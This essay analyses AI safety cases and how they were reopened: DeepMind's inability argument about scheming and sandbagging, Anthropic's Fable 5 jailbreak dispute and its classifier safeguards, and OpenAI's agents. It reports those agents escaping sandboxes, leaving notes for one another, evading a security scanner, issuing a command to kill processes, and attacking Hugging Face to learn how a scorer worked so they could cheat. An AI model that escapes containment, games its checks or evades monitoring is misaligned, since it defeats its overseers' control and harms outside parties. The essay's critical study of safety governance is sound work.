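The first step of the safety case assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The reviewers offered two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both disasters required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not stealth.

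Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both incidents were accidents, whereas most of the safety case concerns deliberate harm. This difference matters less if the claim is read as broadly as in the company's diagram of the argument, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional. On that reading, oversight is supposed to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemes, and the CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against relying on it to do so.

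The outage is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming. It shows that a harmful change can get past ordinary controls, and a saboteur could submit the same change. But engineers make an enormous number of changes, and only the rare disasters become famous. A saboteur does not know which faulty change will get through, and every failed attempt may attract attention.

An AI agent may have more chances than a person to make a dangerous change. If controls catch 99 per cent of dangerous changes and an agent submits 200 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 per cent. A company would probably dismiss an engineer long before the 200th dangerous mistake, but it might treat an agent's mistakes as ordinary bugs, especially if different teams found them. Phuong and colleagues listed AI agents' speed and greater opportunities as reasons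 to doubt the comparison with employees. This is a stronger objection than either accident, and Google could test it by planting faults in its own code and measuring how often reviewers catch them.

An appendix to the review mentions a third case, the French bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately hid bets that led to a loss of about €4.9 billion in 2008. His concealment makes the case a closer match. Google DeepMind could reply that he was one of the exceptionally skilled people its claim already allows for. The safety case does not define "top human-level" stealth, so nobody can tell whether he is a counter-example or an exception.

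### How long an inability argument lasts

Phuong and colleagues limited their case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable conditions, such as a test score that would end it early. Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which now requires signatories to state foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their safety justification.

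Such conditions matter especially for this argument because the developer is trying to improve the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. Situational awareness helps an agent find the tools and settings it needs for a job. Planning and creativity make it more useful but also help it find a route that nobody is watching. A model that understands what people believe can explain things better and deceive them more easily. EDF had every reason to hope that cracks would spread slowly at Hunterston, whereas Google DeepMind invests in making its models more capable, and if that investment succeeds, the inability argument will eventually fail.

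Failed tests also become less reassuring as models improve. In an invented example, the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has the dangerous abilities. A model without them fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with them fails 10 per cent. If the new model fails, that chance drops to about 3 per cent. If half of the models with these abilities would fail on purpose, the same result would lower the chance only to about 13 per cent.

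Google DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging was possible, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out. A model must be aware of its situation to recognise a test, so the concern grows with the ability the tests are supposed to detect. The company cannot dismiss this concern by assuming the model has no reason to deceive its testers, because the safety case is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned.

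In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier AI safety cases more generally for concentrating on the moment of release. In older industries, they write, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision. A maintained case would also give outsiders something current to review. The external review of Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared eleven months after the safety case, long after the four-month limit had passed.

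### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind repeated the tests for its next major model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that a similar earlier version of the model solved three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The company judged that the final version was not materially more capable, and again concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed for scheming.

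The new tests updated only the second step of the argument. The company cited the 2025 paper for the first step, that severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers later found some of the weakest support in this step, including a comparison with employees that they called an "intuitive analogy".

Google DeepMind also used the inability claim to judge how serious a warning from outside testers was. The testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company acknowledged that this could affect users, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. It relied on the claim in this way although the same report describes the misalignment tests as exploratory, with no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

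Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro made further gains on misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the level of concern, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He complained that the company gave a summary but no detailed results, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how close the model was to that level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the exploratory levels with a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the external review. If a model is below this level, the company treats the misalignment risk as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to harm. The company can still accept the risk from a model that reaches the level if safeguards reduce it enough, or if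 the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead it to cause significant harm.

The inability argument is still used for less capable models, while more capable ones need a different justification. This is a sensible response to an argument that will eventually fail as models improve, and it gives misalignment tests a formal role in decisions. But the new justification depends partly on judging a model's tendencies, which the original case avoided. The framework also requires a safety case only at higher capability levels, so a model that has just become too capable for the inability argument needs only a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the danger left after safeguards.

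The company had a chance to see the reviewers' draft before publication, so the dates do not show whether their criticism influenced the new rules.

### Criticism that nobody must answer

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report from that summer, and the second, in March 2026, covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had more access than the six outsiders had at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic responded to METR's reviews.

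Access changes what a reviewer can conclude. The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's case found no log of possible hazards, no target for how far to reduce the risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. They could not tell whether the company lacked these documents or had not published them. A reviewer with access can ask, and a developer that responds can correct a misunderstanding or add the missing evidence. But a reviewer who depends on the developer's cooperation may hesitate to publish harsh findings. The six outsiders did not depend on it because they worked mainly from published documents.

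Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish as much of the argument as possible, describe any confidential evidence and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They say developers should also state which decision the case supports, which version of the model it covers and what would overturn it. Ideally, reviewers could run their own tests and inspect records of the model's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues also want companies, not individual employees, to sign safety cases, so that staff can accept criticism more easily and the organisation takes responsibility.

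Speed is a problem for this proposal. One round of review took four person-months, and the reviewers leave open whether a developer under commercial pressure could wait for several.

The outside reviewers found defeaters, but their review did not reopen the safety claim. A defeater has no official effect until someone with the power to decide considers it, and nobody with that power was obliged to do so. By contrast, someone who petitions the NRC about a reactor at least receives a written explanation if the agency refuses to act. It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind had formally accepted the claim as a basis for release.

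Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has no equivalent. A later version of a model needs a full new assessment only if its capabilities have changed enough that they could undermine the justification for accepting its risks, so a flaw in the reasoning about an unchanged model does not require one. The company must review the framework itself at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. It can consider outside research in these reviews, but it decides which research matters and does not promise to answer critics.

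Outsiders can still use the criticism in their own decisions. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues returned to Google DeepMind's argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using the example of a hypothetical robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products. They started from the published scheming case and withdrew its assumption about human oversight. They found that such customers would benefit from safety cases for the AI models they buy, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

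## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn three days after release and restored

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case could criticise it but had no power over the model. The US government, by contrast, forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them, and on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every customer. It came back on 1 July with an improved filter.

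### The claim at release

Anthropic offered one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore could not make an inability argument for Fable 5, and its safety claim depended on the safeguards.

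The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for dangerous requests and answers. If one detected a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the service passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a safety margin, because a trick that got slightly past the classifiers would then reach only low-risk material. Anthropic admitted that some harmless requests would be blocked at first, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

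A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one works for only a few. Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 without finding one. According to the trade publication VKTR, Anthropic also acknowledged at release that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could catch attacks that got through.

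The test result supports this caution. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as one about every 330 hours. A hundred attackers working ten hours each would put in as many hours as the whole test.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model card as saying that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS does not call the jailbreak universal, so this does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim, but it shows that skilled testers had made quick progress before the release.

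Anthropic restated its claim in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the safeguards would make most jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, monitoring would catch successful attacks, and the remaining risk would be comparable to that of models already on sale. Anthropic was therefore allowing for some failures of the safeguards and judging the risk by comparison with other companies' models, and both points became important within days.

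### The order and the suspension

Before the order, a researcher had publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

The Amazon report had far greater consequences. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CNAS says US officials heard of similar results from several other companies.

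Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

| Date | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public | Trusted partners only |
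| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | Off | Off |
| 26 June | The government approves a partial return | Off | Some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Off | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access | Open to the public | Some US organisations, with talks on adding more |

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government could approve its users individually. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers.

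### The disputed refusal

According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the government's security concern. The fullest public account of the government's side came the next day from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the administration's lead official on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports what he wrote.

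Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. It issued the order reluctantly, only after he refused, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, even though it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

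Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it called the affair a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be true. Amodei may have declined to withdraw the model because he thought the finding was minor, and officials may have seen that as a refusal to take a warning seriously.

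A person close to the White House told Semafor that Amazon had raised the alarm and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it had a financial reason not to harm the company.

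Semafor also cited an unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was a reason for the order, fixing Fable 5's classifiers would not have resolved it.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was suing. Sacks denied any connection. Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, summarised reporting by Axios three days after the order. One unnamed source in that reporting suggested that Anthropic might only need to change its attitude. The remark is weak evidence of what officials wanted, but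 the order gave Anthropic no technical standard to meet.

### Failure or added danger

Sacks thought the evidence only had to show that the safeguard had failed, while Anthropic thought it also had to show that the failure gave attackers something they could not already get elsewhere.

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. His position is stronger than a demand for perfect safeguards, because Anthropic had described the underlying model as exceptionally dangerous and only the safeguards kept the public from using its dangerous abilities. When someone bypasses such safeguards within three days, officials have reason to doubt them as a whole, whatever that person obtained.

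In response, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It then tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On this view, switching Fable 5 off protected nobody, because an attacker could get the same help from another model. Anthropic also argued that if withdrawal were the standard response to a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new frontier model.

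Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and its announcement gives no success rates. The rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. A model also finds a flaw more easily if the tester already knows which code contains one. Still, anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests on publicly available models, so a false claim would have been risky. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but said it knew little about the specifics.

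The comparison shows what the jailbreak produced, but the government also had to worry about what it might produce next. A jailbreak that brings out ordinary abilities may, with some work, bring out exceptional ones. A minor jailbreak is therefore more worrying if such jailbreaks are rare in sound safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that Fable 5's safeguards have a serious hole. If there is one, testers have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least a minor jailbreak in the first few days. If testers would also find a minor jailbreak in sound safeguards 40 per cent of the time, finding one raises the probability of a serious hole only to about 10 per cent. If they would find one in sound safeguards only 5 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 46 per cent.

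Anthropic had said in advance that narrow jailbreaks were to be expected, and experience with earlier models supports this. According to CNAS, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That failure was broader than the one Anthropic described, but it did not lead to an export-control order. The government could reply that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak mattered less because the model was less capable. That is a fair reason to investigate Fable 5 more urgently, but it does not show that the Amazon technique gave access to Fable 5's exceptional abilities.

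Hunterston's operator had decided in advance how to respond if the reactor exceeded its cautious limit. Anthropic had a safety margin, but the AI industry had no agreed rule for how to respond when someone entered it.

Evidence that a safeguard failed is a good reason to reopen the claim, since the developer has to find out how far the failure extends. Suspending the model during the review also requires evidence of added danger, or good reason to think the technique will soon create it. Anthropic had options short of switching Fable 5 off. For example, it could have used its existing system to send every request involving computer security to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks.

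### Safety review through an export control

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and American law can treat giving a foreign national access to it within the United States as an export. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

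This was an unusual way to reopen a safety claim because the order, on its face, dealt with who could use the models, not whether they were safe. An American attacker could have exploited the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. By contrast, when the US health secretary suspends a drug as an imminent hazard, the law requires a finding of danger and a prompt hearing for the company.

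The government's speed is easier to defend. If the jailbreak had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, each day of delay would have given more people time to exploit the jailbreak, and publishing a detailed explanation could have helped them find it. But the risk of publishing details does not explain why, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company itself only verbal evidence.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also called for a predictable process, though it questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all. It disclosed that Andrew Ng, a member of its team, sits on Amazon's board.

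CNAS proposed a permanent procedure for handling reports of jailbreaks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive the reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. Depending on the results, the response could range from a simple repair to identity checks on users or a complete shutdown. Under this procedure, officials would have compared Fable 5 with other models themselves before deciding whether to switch it off.

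Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the order, delayed the full public release of its GPT-5.6 models. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government required a preview of the models' capabilities before the wider release in July.

### The terms of return

The parties settled by negotiation. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Four days later, the government lifted the controls.

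Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks and 2 per cent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and about 20,000 harmless requests. Within days of the model's return, users complained of tighter restrictions on programming and of blocked questions about basic biology.

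The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, the new classifier did little to reduce the danger from the jailbreak as Amazon reported it. It would mainly help by stopping attackers from developing the technique into something that used Fable 5's exceptional abilities. Anthropic could therefore accept the repair without conceding that the flaw had been serious, and the government could still say that Anthropic had made the repair it asked for.

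Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government evaluators will get expanded early access to the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
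- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Early access is probably the most useful of these, because officials could find a jailbreak before the public depended on the model. It would not have guaranteed a different result in June, since the US government had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before release.

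Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a favourable verdict. Even if that description is accurate, strong safeguards may not be enough for a model this capable.

Later evidence gives the safeguards some support. After Fable 5's return, the research organisation FAR.AI tried several hundred thousand prompts on leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although FAR.AI broke two rival models cheaply. In September Anthropic published a report on the most notable misuse it had found since December. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic's report is weaker evidence because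 it could include only the misuse the company had detected.

The government opened the dispute by fiat, acting before anyone had settled how serious the jailbreak was. The dispute ended with a bargain and partly by redefinition, as Anthropic shifted its main argument from whether this jailbreak justified a recall to the lack of a common standard for judging jailbreaks. That problem was real, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to help solve it, but a future standard did not settle whether the order of 12 June had been justified.

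### Scoring a jailbreak

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in early July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The draft has four criteria, and CNAS had proposed a similar set a few days earlier.

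| Anthropic's criterion | What it measures | Nearest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct attack tasks it works for | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | No close match |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Diffusion |

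CNAS's fourth criterion, depth, asks whether a jailbreak works only for one exchange or also for a long task carried out by an agent.

Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may not lower the final level but may raise it, for example if no quick repair exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

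If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. This rule builds Anthropic's position in the June dispute into the scale. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak would count as informational, however easily an attacker could find and use it.

The score also depends on when someone calculates it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before it became public would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

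A lower score makes sense for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair. It is less reassuring when the score falls because another company has released a dangerous model. By September 2026 GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had produced working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic again ran the tests, but the article says that CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3. A jailbreak that exposed this ability in Fable 5 would have counted as a large capability gain in June and a much smaller one by the autumn, even though attackers as a group had become more dangerous.

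A developer can still use the scale to decide which of its own jailbreaks to fix first, but not to judge whether the total danger from all available models is acceptable. If every developer excuses its failures by pointing to the others, none of them has to reduce that total. The EU's AI Office had a similar concern about developers relaxing their rules because a competitor has released something unsafe.

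By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Kumari reported in *Explained* that the Forum had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework and would take comments until 21 December. The framework's four factors closely match Anthropic's. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one.

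The Forum scores each factor from zero to three. It treats capability gain as the most important factor and uses it to set a minimum and a maximum for the rating. This corrects a weakness of simply adding the scores, which can give a jailbreak with one serious feature the same total as one with several minor ones. The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and it advised against relying on the framework while the consultation continued.

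Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report new cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised it for not requiring a confidentiality agreement and for letting researchers warn other affected companies. But the programme does not pay researchers or cover jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

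A common scale would have narrowed the argument in June to whether, and how reliably, other models could match what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic's draft names no one to settle that question when a developer and a government disagree. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which could run the tests themselves rather than rely on the developer's results.

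## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: pausing after an incident and deciding to resume

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order, but OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its models in 2026 and when to resume them. Most of its pauses affected models that the public could not use. Before releasing a model, developers train and test it, and often let staff use it. An agent, a model that can use tools to carry out long tasks by itself, can cause harm at any of these stages. OpenAI had accepted the claim that its agents were safe to train, test and use internally because it kept them contained.

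The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with restricted network access. Many had no direct connection to the internet. When they needed software, they fetched it from Artifactory, an internal store that did have a connection. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said these controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threats it knew about. It explained its reasoning more plainly after a later breach. In a report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

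### The first pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods, which a limited number of staff could use. In one test, they told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. On another task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

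OpenAI paused access to the model. The company built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before the announcement but did not say how long the pause had lasted.

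The severity ratings should be read with some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so it was partly luck that no harm resulted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Other agents had been escaping since May. Some left notes for one another in Artifactory, and on 26 May agents used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

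Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, security staff took the system offline. They closed the known routes and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the agents' communication was. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

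OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They already knew how to produce the required answers but thought the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so cheating would have worked without the attack.

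The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A reader commenting on the online edition of *Brief independent investigation* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The bigger limitation for the decision to resume is that the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't assess whether restarting them was safe.

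Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security tools raised a new alert on 19 July, and the next day the company linked its own agents to the attack. OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test involved, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

A broader pause followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that, for two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. The company restarted it after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental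 runs.

The attack was only one reason for these delays. On 7 August OpenAI had also concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Because the two reasons overlapped, outsiders could not easily tell what OpenAI had to fix before it could resume.

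### The September incident

On 20 September, an agent in training was searching a stored copy of the web to identify a person from biographical clues. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones.

Monitoring produced an alert. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and this caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

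OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and run more simulated attacks on the system. It also abandoned the model involved, although the model's training had already penalised this behaviour correctly.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after its September pause but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By the company's count, the pause lasted 11 days.

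| Pause | What stopped | For how long | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Internal use of the model | Undisclosed | Better results when OpenAI replayed past failures |
| Early July | Cybersecurity tests | Two to three days | OpenAI had closed the known routes |
| After the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements |
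| After 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Simulated attacks, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. But the rules for stopping and restarting individual experiments were less clear, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

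OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody had yet accepted the model for public use, so OpenAI had no release decision to reopen. It still had to justify releasing the model, and the test results made that harder.

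### A standard nobody had written down

After the first pause, a critic objected that OpenAI had restored access to the long-horizon model using a standard nobody had formalised. The replay test supports this objection. The safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions than a system that had failed, but that doesn't show how many still get through. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it at least published a blocking rate for the reported technique. OpenAI's replays also came from the kind of failures that had guided its repairs, so they were a poor test of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

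OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer must also learn from limited, monitored use. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence if staff can stop the model before it does much harm. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards after restoring access. However, it had not applied the same protections to all its internal tests, and during those weeks agents in a test that lacked them attacked Hugging Face. The results from staff use therefore provided little evidence about whether OpenAI's agents were safe elsewhere in the company.

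The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a model with critical capabilities is in development. Under this standard, two people who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough. Developers' policies generally give more detail on which capabilities should trigger action than on what would justify resuming. Security against theft is an exception, since the research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

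Without a written standard, it is also hard to tell whether OpenAI closed the dispute by authority or by fiat, since either could have led to the same announcement. It was closure by authority if the Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence against a fixed requirement, and by fiat if managers simply decided that the delay had lasted long enough.

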